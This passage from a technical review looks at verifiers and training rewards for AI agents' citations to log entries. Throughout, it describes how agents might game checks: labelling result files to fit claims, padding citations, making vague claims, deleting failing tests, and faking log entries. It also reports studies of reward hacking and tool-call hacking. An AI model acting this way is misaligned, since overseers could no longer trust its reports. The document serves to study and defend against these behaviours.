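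GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had the worst result here, although the other checker had certified more of its numbers than it had for any other agent except GPT-6 Astra. The two checkers were used on different tasks and looked for different faults. An agent may label its experimental results clearly and still write an answer by hand when a task lets it do so without penalty.

Origin labels would not catch most misattribution. If an agent reports the baseline's accuracy as its own method's, the number still counts as derived because it appeared in a command's output. The labels help with numbers that have no visible origin, which may pass a search of the result files by coincidence.

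### Would the checker survive as a training reward?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues designed their checker for audits. They don't discuss using it as a training reward or how an agent might learn to satisfy it, so the following concern is untested.

The agent writes the programs that run its experiments, so it chooses the names of its result files and the labels inside them. In the 0.1000 example, the checker found no label that fitted the claim. The agent could have had a script write a summary file with the entry "matched_raw_sensor_encoder: 0.1000". The value would match exactly, and the label would repeat the paper's wording. The decoys would probably fail, because no neighbouring value would have that label. The checker would then certify a misattributed number, and the same method would work for an invented one.

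The nearest evidence comes from a test by Sediqin and colleagues, who inserted correct answers into runs that their method had cleared. The method flagged 36 of 38 cases when the inserted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when executed code wrote the value. They acknowledge that a fabricated value written by a script looks derived. The test shows that this weakness exists, but because no agent had trained against the method, it doesn't show that agents would learn to exploit it.

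Agents' own files can mislead even without such pressure. In one run described by Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch program. It then built a completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

Rewarding certified numbers might still have good effects at first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend descriptive labels and suggest inserting values into reports directly from result files instead of retyping them, and the reward would encourage both. The danger is that an agent may start choosing labels to fit the sentences it wants to write rather than to describe the experiments. It could also avoid the checker by reporting fewer decimals, or raise its scores by putting each number in a very short sentence.

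The model verifier might give a clearer training signal at first. It accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers and 36% of the unsupported ones, compared with 49% and 13% for the checker. The selection-error test gives 0.20 for the model and 0.32 for the checker on pairs of one traceable and one unsupported number. But the model read the entries the checker's search found, so a misleading label could cause it to make mistakes too.

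Some research systems give the agent less control over the record. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a registry that stores every value the experiments produce, separately for each experimental condition. The agent that writes the paper can read the registry but can't change it, and the system rejects the paper if a number in the results section doesn't match the registry. In *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024), the system links each number in a paper to the lines of code that produced it.

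These designs make it harder to add a convenient entry after the experiments. They offer less protection if the same agent writes the experiment code, because that code could mislabel a result before the system records it. A link to the code at least lets a reviewer see whether a line calculates a value or just prints it.

A developer could test the concern with little effort before training anything, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues have released their labels and code, and the agents' files are public. The developer could instruct a model to add summary files to the 18 labelled papers to get as many numbers certified as possible, without changing the papers' text. The developer would then count how many of the 47 misattributed numbers the checker newly certified.

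## How can a verifier tell whether each citation is needed, and whether the agent used it?

An agent may cite several other entries alongside the entry or run that supports its claim. The verifier can find out which citations the claim needs by removing one at a time and judging whether the rest still support it. This requires only the report and the log, but finding out whether the agent relied on an entry requires an experiment on the agent's model.

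### Removing one citation at a time

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a widely used version of the first test. Their benchmark, ALCE, scores answers that cite retrieved passages. A judge model first reads all the passages cited for a statement together. If they don't support the statement, every citation attached to it scores 0. If they do, a citation scores 0 only when it is irrelevant, which requires both of these conditions:

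(a) the cited passage does not support the statement on its own; and

(b) the other cited passages still support the statement without it.

In the padded report, C1 ("parser.py was changed") cites E1 to E8. E3 and E6 each record an edit to the file, so condition (a) doesn't hold for them and both keep their score. None of the other six supports the claim alone, and the claim is still supported if any one of them is removed, so all six are irrelevant. Across all three claims, the rule gives a precision of 3/24, the same as judging each citation separately.

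The two methods differ when a claim needs two entries together. Suppose the agent had run the tests again at the end, logged as E9, and claimed that "the tests were run after the last edit", citing E6 and E9. Neither entry shows the order by itself, so a judge who reads them separately would reject both. Both count under the ALCE rule, because removing either one leaves the claim unsupported. The verifier must still search the log for later edits.

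Duplicate entries cause the opposite problem. The careful report cites E3 and E6 for C1, and either would be enough. A stricter rule that drops every removable citation would discard both, because each is removable while the other is present, and would leave a true claim with no evidence. Condition (a) prevents this. To shorten the list as far as possible, a verifier can remove citations one at a time, checking after each removal whether the rest still support the claim. It would keep either E3 or E6, depending on which it tried removing first.

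The ALCE rule fails when duplicate citations support part of a joint claim. Suppose the agent writes "parser.py was edited and the fix was pushed" and cites E3, E6 and E8. E3 can't support the whole sentence, and E6 and E8 support it without E3, so E3 counts as irrelevant. E6 counts as irrelevant for the same reason, so precision is 1/3 even though all three citations are good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overlooks partial support. Splitting the sentence into two claims solves the problem here, but a claim about order can't be split. If the agent had run the tests twice after E6 and cited both runs for such a claim, both would count as irrelevant.

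### When a spare citation is honest

Gao and colleagues chose not to require the smallest possible set of citations. People often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and readers may want more than one source for medical advice. In a log, a second entry adds corroboration if it could have come out differently. Running a test on the agent's machine and again on an outside service, with the same version, gives two chances to catch a fault, while two entries that print the same saved test output give only one. The leave-one-out rule treats both pairs alike, so the verifier would have to read the commands that produced the entries to tell them apart.

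A trainer who scores citations against a fixed list of correct entries can end up rewarding padding. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents that state the same fact in several places, such as a chart and the sentence describing it. One benchmark for such documents requires a model to cite every passage on an annotated list, so a model that cites one sufficient copy loses credit for the rest.

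Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems, giving full credit for citing any one of several equivalent passages. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model rose from 20th to 4th place, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and GPT-4.1-mini from 10th to 21st. The two that fell cited about five passages per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited at most two. A language model did the annotation, though two human reviewers largely agreed with it on a sample. For the parser log, the list of correct evidence for C1 should read "E3 or E6", not "E3 and E6", so that citing either one earns full credit.

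Capping the number of citations is a less precise way to discourage padding. ALCE allows at most three per statement, on the grounds that more usually don't help. That limit would cut the padded report from 24 citations to nine and still leave room for a second test run. But a claim that all 12 services restarted may need 12 entries, and the cap would force the agent to leave some out or split the claim.

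A small penalty per citation doesn't cap the number of citations. Suppose a supported claim earns 1 point and each citation loses 0.02. The 12 entries then lose 0.24 points, much less than the claim earns. A second test run is worth citing only if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 2 percentage points, which it can't do if the verifier already accepts the first. Even a tiny penalty could therefore train agents to leave out honest corroboration. Penalizing only the citations that fail the leave-one-out rule would avoid most of this problem.

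### Removing evidence from what the model reads

A judge can apply all these rules without knowing how the agent reached its claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused the model to write it. If an agent misread E4 as a run of the full test suite, a corroborative search for C2 would find nothing, but a contributive search should find E4.

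ContextCite uses context ablation, which means removing parts of the context (the text the model reads before writing). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can keep a finished statement fixed, remove some of the context, and calculate how likely the model would then have been to write that statement. ContextCite does this 32 to 256 times, removing a random selection of sentences each time. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score, and the fitting method pushes most of the weights to zero.

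Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences. This lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing those picked by simpler methods, including one that measures the effect of removing each sentence separately. When a malicious instruction they planted in the context changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

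Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned ablation into a reward for citing. If r is the statement, C the whole context and E the cited text, the reward has two terms:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

reward = necessity + sufficiency = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a model would write "14 targeted tests passed" with probability 0.50 given the whole log, 0.05 given the log without E4, and 0.40 given only E4. Using natural logarithms, necessity is 2.30, sufficiency is −0.22, and the reward is 2.08.

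Suppose the model cites the entire log. "E alone" is then the whole log, so sufficiency is 0, and necessity compares the whole log with an empty one. If the model would write the statement with probability 0.04 given no log, the reward is log(0.50 ÷ 0.04), or 2.53, which is higher than the reward for the exact citation.

Chuang and colleagues ran into this problem in training. For each statement, they sampled ten lists of citations, excluded very long ones, and trained the model to prefer the list with the highest reward to its original list. The preferred lists were slightly longer, and the model learned to cite more text. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter original lists until the lengths matched. The table gives citation quality on one of their five test sets and the average citation length.

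| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.9 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Unequal lengths | 62.9 | 64.4 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Equal lengths, 2,000 examples | 82.3 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Equal lengths, 8,000 examples | 75.3 | 63.6 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Matching the lengths worked at first, but citations became longer than ever when training continued on more examples. The reward needs some other limit on length, because it penalises extra citations only when they distract the model.

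Across all five test sets, average F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when the researchers only selected the best lists, to 77.9 with training alone, and to 79.1 with both. A separate model calculated F1 by judging whether the cited text supported each statement. The gain shows that the citations fitted the statements better, but it doesn't measure whether the citing model used the cited text.

### What removal misses

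If a context contains the same fact twice, removing one copy may not change the answer. Yuan and colleagues covered up the annotated evidence in documents and asked four models the same questions again. When the input still contained a copy of the evidence, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every annotated copy, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of correct answers, removing only one copy made the evidence look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact. With copies present, ContextCite gave the original evidence about a third of its usual score because it divided the credit among the copies.

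These figures come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the inputs always included a copy. Logs also contain many repeats, so a tester should remove all copies of a fact together. Even then, the test shows only that the model depended on the fact, not which copy it read.

Removal is also less reliable when the model already knows the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) instead takes a value, typically a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changes it to a false one throughout the passages, and asks again. A model that repeats the original value must have answered from memory. Across six open-weight models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation.

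The rate depends on how plausible the false value is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false dates were off by two to five years and 16.3% when they were off by more than a century. A model may have read the passage and rejected the false value as implausible.

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether other methods could identify claims made from memory without asking the question again. They report the probability that a method rates a random claim made from memory as more suspicious than one taken from the passages, so 0.5 is chance.

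| Method | Average over six models |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| SelfCite's necessity term | 0.59 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| SelfCite's sufficiency term | 0.67 |
| Comparing predictions for the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.79 |

ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51. Removing a passage takes away support for every possible value, whereas inserting a false value forces the model to choose between values. Even the best method in the table mostly detects what the model already knew. One model could have produced 220 of the values without any passages, but when the passages were altered, it followed them for 191 of those values.

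Support checking evidently did poorly because the small judge model missed contradictions between the claims and the cited passages. Abbas and colleagues instead argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use, but they had removed the original value from every passage in this test, so a competent support check should have rejected those claims.

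Replacing values looks like the better test for agent reports. A tester could change E4 from 14 passes to 13 passes and one failure, then ask the agent to write the report again. If the agent still reported 14 passes, it would not have taken the number from the altered entry. The tester would have to change every copy of the result, including those in the agent's own messages. In their first attempt, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Capable agents may also notice the change, as the largest model in their experiment did in about a quarter of cases.

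### Why agents are harder to test

An agent's later actions depend on earlier results. If E4 had shown a failure, the agent might have made a different edit at E6, so a log with a new E4 and the old E6 describes a run that might never have happened.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) compares methods that rank the parts of a run, such as messages, tool outputs and memories, by how much each contributed to the agent's behaviour.

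*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing steps because the removal puts the agent in a situation unlike those it normally meets. Instead, it has the same agent choose the step again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses this approach to find the step that caused a failure. The agent repeatedly redoes one step and continues from there, and Shah compares how often the run ends badly.

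Repeating an early step also changes every later one, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the difficulty is the same as with joint evidence. Depending on how the test treats the other step, both look fully responsible or neither does. Shapley values average each step's effect over different combinations of the others. In an artificial example, they gave two equal causes shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases.

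Replays also take a lot of compute. Hosted models can respond differently to identical input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so a single repeat proves little. Repeating each of the 59 actions in a median coding session 20 times would take 1,180 partial runs. Rerunning a tool that pushes code or refunds a customer is also unsafe, so Shah uses simulated tools.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a source would stop an agent from breaking the rules in a simulated bank. Only one case qualified, and the test couldn't show whether removing the source made a difference, because the agent didn't break the rules again in two reruns with the source or in two without it.

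A tester can avoid most of these problems by keeping the log's actions fixed and asking only for a new report. SelfCite's reward would then need two calculations per claim. But an agent with a long log may write its report from a summary. If the summary already mentioned the tests, removing E4 afterwards would have no effect, even though the claim originally came from E4. The tester would have to change E4 before the agent summarised it, then have the agent rewrite both the summary and the report.

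*Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through a conversation in stages, back to the event where it began. With ContextCite as the scoring method, each call requires 64 passes over the conversation. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) avoids these repeated passes by having a judge read an entry from the agent's memory, what came before it, and the agent's later actions, then assess whether the agent used the entry. This is much more practical, but it can only show that the entry probably had an influence.

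### Planting decoys in a log

A tester can also examine how an agent chooses citations by adding a decoy log entry that shares words with a claim but doesn't support it. Nobody seems to have published this test on agent logs. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) uses similar decoys, such as a forum thread that shares keywords with the one under investigation, but it places them in the websites that agents visit and tests the agents' decisions rather than their citations.

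Adapted from the planting test for retrieved passages, a version for the parser log could work as follows:

1. Choose a claim, such as C3, "the fix is on the branch".
2. In one copy of the log, add an entry before E8 that prints a line of documentation: "Check that the fix is on the branch before closing an issue."
3. In a second copy, add a control entry in the same place, with the same command and a line of similar length that shares no important words with the claim.
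4. Have the agent write its report from each copy, and count how often it cites the added entry for C3.

The difference between the two rates measures the effect of the shared words. The original log can't serve as the control, because it has no added entry to cite. Adding an entry also renumbers the push from E8 to E9, and an agent that mixes up the numbers might cite the new E8 by accident. With the control, this mistake happens equally often in both copies. A tester would need about 140 claims in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 15% from one of 5%.

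The tester should also record whether the decoy replaces the right citation or joins it. A passing test run on an older version would be a harder decoy, and citing one is a mistake found in real reports. The tester could also remove the push and leave only the decoy. A careful agent would then drop C3 or say that the push was unconfirmed, while an agent that matches words would cite the documentation. As with the planting test, passing would not prove that the agent used what it cited.

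### What a verifier can test from outside

A deployed verifier usually has the report and the log but no access to the model that wrote the report. It can still test whether a citation is needed, because the leave-one-out rule requires only a judge. It can't establish that the agent used the cited source, but it can sometimes rule this out, for example when the agent cites a file it never opened.

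Yun and colleagues wrote a program to show how much can be determined from the records alone. It lists the earlier records that contain a value and identifies which of them the agent cited, but the researchers state that it doesn't test influence. The program also needs a table linking each citation to its record. When they withheld that table from a model called Sonnet, it asserted a link in 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the table. Because 22 of those links were correct, a score based only on correct answers would have hidden most of the guessing.

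Anyone who can send altered logs to the agent's model can run decoy and replacement tests, because these tests only compare written reports. Ablation also requires the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which closed frontier models don't expose. The agent's developer could therefore test on a sample of logs, whenever the agent changes, whether it uses the logs it cites, and have the verifier check in every report whether each citation is needed.

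## What should a training reward for evidence-backed reports contain?

A training reward has to combine all these checks into one number per attempt. Three published rewards for search agents give credit for citations, but all three fail to catch padding because the judge assesses the cited sources together, without checking what each one adds. Adding a precision term for individual citations fixes this. It is harder to stop an agent from exploiting what the reward leaves out, such as a failure that the report never mentions.

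### Three published rewards

*DR Tulu* scores the claims in long research answers one by one. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) checks the facts an agent needs to reach a short answer. *PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores citations at each step of a search. The table applies these three rewards to the reports on the parser fix, with some adaptation because they were designed for web research. The scores assume a judge that never misreads the entries it sees.

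| Reward | Padded | Misattributed | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DR Tulu*, citation reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues, if the fix works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ma and colleagues, citation term | +1 | +1 | +1 |

*DR Tulu* calculates an F1 for each claim c and then combines the average with a presence check:

f(c) = 2 × r(c) × p(c) ÷ (r(c) + p(c))

citation reward = 0.6 × average f(c) + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

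Here r(c) is the judge's score of 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well the cited passages together support the claim. The precision term, p(c), reflects only whether the judge finds the same combined text relevant to the claim, so it stays at 1 even when seven useless entries are cited beside a useful one. The padded report therefore earns 0.80, the same as the misattributed one. If each claim's precision were counted per citation, the padded report would earn about 0.52. The careful report loses a little because E4 alone supports only part of its sentence about the tests.

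A claim without a citation gets an F1 of 1 if the judge classifies it as not needing one. Adding four such claims would raise the misattributed report's reward from 0.80 to 0.91. A separate term adds a third of a point per search query, for up to three queries, whatever the searches return.

Zhang and colleagues start from the question. Suppose it asks for the birthplace of the director of a prize-winning film. A model first lists the facts to establish: a film won the prize, a certain person directed it, and that person was born in a certain town. For each attempt, a judge then takes three steps:

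1. It checks that the answer names the film, the director and the town.
2. It collects what the agent saw on all the pages it cited, and checks whether this text supports each fact.
3. It keeps only the facts that connect to the final answer through shared names. If the agent names another film that also won the prize, that fact has support but no link to the director, so it doesn't count.

The reward combines the share of facts that survive with the correctness of the answer:

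reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts ÷ best share in the group)

"Correct" is 1 or 0, and the group is all attempts at the same question. Zhang and colleagues anticipated padding and read at most 20 cited addresses per answer, but extra citations below that limit carry no penalty.

For the parser fix, the facts could be that the file changed, that the full suite passes on the pushed version, and that the fix is on the branch. Each report establishes two of the three. If the reports form one group, dividing each report's share by the best share gives them all a score of 1. If the judge wrongly accepts E4 as proof that the full suite passes, the careful report drops to 0.90 and the other two stay at 1. If the fix doesn't work, every report gets 0, so an agent gains nothing by admitting that it failed.

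The third step is still worth borrowing. In a log, code versions could serve as the names. The test run at E4 would then have no link to the version pushed at E8, so a program that followed the links would catch the misattribution.

Ma and colleagues designed their reward, Proof-of-Use, against what they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes calls that look right and raise its reward but doesn't use what they return. After each tool call, the agent must declare whether the output was helpful and cite the passages that helped. The reward is the average of three terms:

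- The citation term is +1 if the declaration has the right form, agrees with itself and cites passages that exist, and −1 otherwise.
- The perturbation term tests one randomly chosen step. If the agent declared the output helpful, the trainer replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. If the agent declared it unhelpful, the trainer inserts a plausible passage and measures how far that probability rises.
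- The answer term averages the answer's word overlap with the correct one and a judge's view of whether it follows from all the cited evidence.

The citation term only checks for presence, so all three parser reports would pass it. The perturbation term tests more than that, but it may encourage padding. Suppose a search returns five passages, two of which contain the needed fact. If the agent cites one of those two, the trainer replaces only that one, and the probability barely falls because the other still contains the fact. If the agent cites all five, the trainer replaces them all and the probability falls much further, so the agent gets a higher reward. The term also tests what the agent declares about the tool output, not what it writes in the answer, so an agent could judge passages sensibly and still answer from memory.

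Ma and colleagues revised the answer term. The first version graded the fit between answer and evidence as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave it a fixed weight. The second uses a faithfulness score from Ragas, an open-source evaluation toolkit, and gives it an adaptive weight. The citation term still checks only presence and consistency.

### What the experiments show

Only *DR Tulu* clearly reports citation quality from a judge not used in training. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the finished model on 100 scientific questions. Reinforcement learning raised citation precision by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0, so the improvement was not limited to the training judge's scores.

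It is much less clear that the citation reward caused the gain, because a larger part of the training reward scored the content of the answers. When the researchers split one run in two, with and without the citation reward, overall performance was comparable. In the main run, they had turned the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and its many judge calls slowed training. Citation quality later fell, and they turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until the end at step 4,000. An agent that has learned to cite well may still need a citation reward to keep doing so.

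The training also produced an exploit that a log reward would be open to, in which a model can maximise citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. In the *DR Tulu* method, a model compares attempts during training and writes new criteria, including negative ones, which can penalise such copying once it appears.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 2,234 questions and compared their reward with one based only on correct answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over four search benchmarks, using the longer of two context limits.

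| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Correct answers only | With citation checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.3% | 28.7% | 36.6% |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers produced no gain at this context length, while adding the citation checks improved both models. A third reward, which gave partial credit for finding the right names but ignored citations, reached 38.4% with the larger model. That suggests the citations mattered, although the third reward also differed by giving partial credit to wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues report that their agents took fewer shortcuts and grounded their reasoning better in evidence. But the benchmark scores count correct answers, so they can't show whether an independent judge would prefer the citations.

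Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on seven question sets. A model judge gave it the highest score on all seven, but it had the best word overlap with the correct answers on only four. GPT-4o-mini judged the evidence during training, and if it also graded the benchmarks, some of that difference could reflect its biases. Training collapsed in its later stages without the part of the reward's answer term that compares the answer with the evidence. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier but took more computation. Ma and colleagues reported results for answers and tool use but did not measure citation quality separately.

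The Proof-of-Use paper's evidence of tool-call hacking comes from a comparison agent that could use web search, a knowledge graph and a browser that opens the pages it found. This agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser. The Proof-of-Use agent made 52% of its calls to web search, 28% to the knowledge graph and 21% to the browser. Lopsided tool use doesn't prove that an agent ignores the results, though, and the Proof-of-Use agent had first imitated GPT-5 runs that followed the required format, which may explain part of its balance. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the tool output with the single word "content". The comparison agent wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent said the output was unhelpful and tried another tool.

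### When a better judge is not enough

A reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a weighted list of criteria, called a rubric, and a model judge decided which criteria an answer met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the training.

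To follow the judge's mistakes, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that an answer had newly been credited with meeting:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medicine, 76% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
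| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's value in training, because the model moves towards the answers that the judge gets wrong. One judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but by the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong in the panel's view.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these wrong credits. In 36.0%, the judge gave credit for a whole criterion when the answer met only part of it, as it would if it accepted 14 targeted tests as proof that the full suite passes. In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left incomplete, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic. A stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but these proportions barely changed between judges, subjects or stages of training.

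*DR Tulu* offers some evidence that a weak judge can be adequate. After 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B both writing the criteria and judging, the model's average score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But the criteria changed along with the model, which may have made them harder to exploit, and the comparison covers overall scores rather than false credits.

The second fault remained with the stronger judge. When the panel of three judges compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

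The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on answers being correct or avoiding something. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than everything that could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they ran each setup only once. The evidence is still relevant to log citations because a reward for supported claims also rewards including things, so such a reward needs deductions as well.

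### A reward for log citations

The findings so far suggest the following scheme, in which the numbers are illustrative and untested in training. A report is scored only if every claim about the work has a citation and every cited log entry exists. A statement that the agent didn't do something needs no citation, because the verifier can search the log for that action. Passing this check earns no reward. The verifier then scores each claim.

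| Verdict on the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| The cited entries support it, and nothing else in the log undermines it | 1 |
| It accurately states that the agent did not check something | 0.5 |
| The log supports it, but the cited entries do not | 0 |
| The log does not settle it | −0.5 |
| The log contradicts it | −1 |

The precision term comes off the average:

reward = average points − 0.5 × share of citations that support nothing

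The share follows the leave-one-out rule, so citing both E3 and E6 for the same edit does not lower the score. Multiplying the average by precision would be a mistake, because low precision would move a negative score closer to zero, and padding would then raise the score of a false report. A report that fails the entry condition should get −1.5, the lowest possible score. If it got more, an agent with a bad report could raise its score by breaking a citation, just as an answer without references could have beaten the average in Goyal's experiment.

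The padded report scores 1, −0.5 and 1 for its claims, an average of 0.5. It loses 0.44 because 21 of its 24 citations support nothing, and ends at 0.06. The misattributed report has the same average, but only one in three of its citations is bad, so it ends at 0.33. In the careful report, the sentence about the tests contains two claims, one supported and one an admission. That report averages 0.875 over four claims and loses nothing for its citations.

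That ranking is right, but the scheme has a serious fault. Deleting C2 from the misattributed report leaves two well-supported claims and a perfect score, so an agent would learn to say nothing about the tests.

The trainer can prevent this by listing, for each task, the questions a report must answer. Here they could be which files changed, whether the full suite passes on the pushed version, and whether the fix is on the branch. An unanswered question scores 0. Claims outside the list enter the average only if their score is negative, so extra true claims can't offset a bad one.

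| Report | Average over its claims | Average over required questions |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Misattributed | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C2 deleted | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Careful | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Agent runs the full suite after E6 and reports the result | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With required questions, the agent gains 0.27 by removing the padded citations and another 0.50 by replacing the unsupported claim with the honest one. Under F1, removing the citations produced the larger gain. The agent scores highest by running the tests, and its score is the same whether they pass or fail, so the trainer should add this reward to the one for completing the task. If the trainer multiplied the two instead, as Zhang and colleagues do, an honest account of a failure would receive no reward.

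These weights tolerate some mistakes by the judge. Falsely claiming that the full suite passes earns more reward on average than admitting the gap only if the judge accepts the claim more than 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues' detector missed only 13% of unfaithful claims, which seems comfortably below that threshold. But training will favour whichever kind of claim the judge accepts most often. If the judge almost never compares the tested version with the pushed one, false claims about versions will earn more reward than honest ones, even if the judge misses few false claims overall.

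An agent can also get a higher reward by padding when it is unsure which log entry supports a claim. Suppose all three claims are true and one entry out of eight supports each. An agent that picks the right entry less than about 71% of the time would get a higher reward by citing all eight. A larger deduction would lower that threshold, but honest agents would then lose more reward when the judge makes a mistake about a single citation.

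### How an agent might exploit it

Vague claims are the easiest way around a support check. "Tests were run on the parser" is true and E4 supports it, so a hurried judge may count it as an answer to the question about the full suite. *DR Tulu* distinguishes criteria that state what an answer must contain from those that only name a topic, which a model can meet with a passing mention. When a model wrote criteria from memory, 22% were specific, compared with 56% when it could search first. In an agent report, the question about tests could require the version tested, the tests selected and the result as separate fields. A program can compare all three with the log, and a vague claim would leave them blank.

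An agent might also create entries to cite them. This is often what the user wants, since running the full suite after E6 creates an entry that supports C2. But it is a problem when the agent controls what the entry shows. The agent could print a reassuring sentence, delete the failing tests before running the suite, or write a new suite that checks nothing. Treating printed text as the agent's own words addresses only the first case. For the others, the verifier could take the pushed version, restore the original test files and run the suite itself. Doing this for every attempt would take a lot of compute, but a random sample may be enough if a faked entry earns the lowest score. The reward should also never increase with the number of checks or tool calls, because an agent could then earn it by making unnecessary calls. The search term in *DR Tulu* does increase this way, up to a limit.

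If long runs are likely to hit a time limit, the credit for admissions may also lead an agent to settle for 0.5 and stop testing. In the experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents that admitted leaving files unread still missed most of the planted defects. A trainer should therefore track how often agents say they didn't check something they could easily have checked, and lower the credit if the rate rises.

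Required questions cover only the failures that the trainer thought of. A report could answer all three and still leave out that a command deleted the wrong directory. A program could add questions from the log by looking for commands that failed and never later succeeded on the same target. In the parser example, it would find E2, where three tests failed in a suite that the agent never ran again. The careful report doesn't mention those failures, so adding this fourth question lowers its score from 0.83 to 0.63. Adding "three tests failed before the fix" to the report, with a citation to E2, would raise the score to 0.88.

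Since a reported failure earns full points, the agent has little reason to avoid commands that might fail. But this reward would still miss harm done by commands that succeeded, such as deleting the wrong directory, which usually produces no error. An agent could also run a command in a way that hides its failure, as the agent that filtered its linter's output may have done by accident.

Trainers can look for some of these faults before and during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training starts. It also describes *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a method that leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. Random omission would need care here, because any step that left out the deduction for contradicted claims would reward false claims. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based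 Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge a known bias and observe when the model starts to exploit it. A trainer could do the same with a judge that ignores code versions, to learn how quickly an agent finds the gap and what the first signs are.

### A second verifier and human checks

The training judge's scores can't be used to detect its mistakes, because they rise as the agent exploits those mistakes. A held-out verifier, which doesn't contribute to the reward, should come from a different model family so that it is less likely to share the judge's weaknesses. In *Rubric Dropout*, such a verifier grades the model's answers every 20 steps, and the researchers track how far the training judge overrates them and which criteria only the judge accepts as met. For log citations, the trainer could calculate the exploitation rate separately for each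 kind of claim, because a rise confined to claims about tests would be easy to miss in the average.

The held-out verifier has to do two separate jobs. Given the required questions, it can find claims that the training judge wrongly accepted, but it can't detect that the questions themselves are incomplete. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel favoured the trained model as long as the panel used the rubric. So the trainer should also give the verifier the log, a report from before training and one from after, but not the questions, and ask which report would serve the user better.

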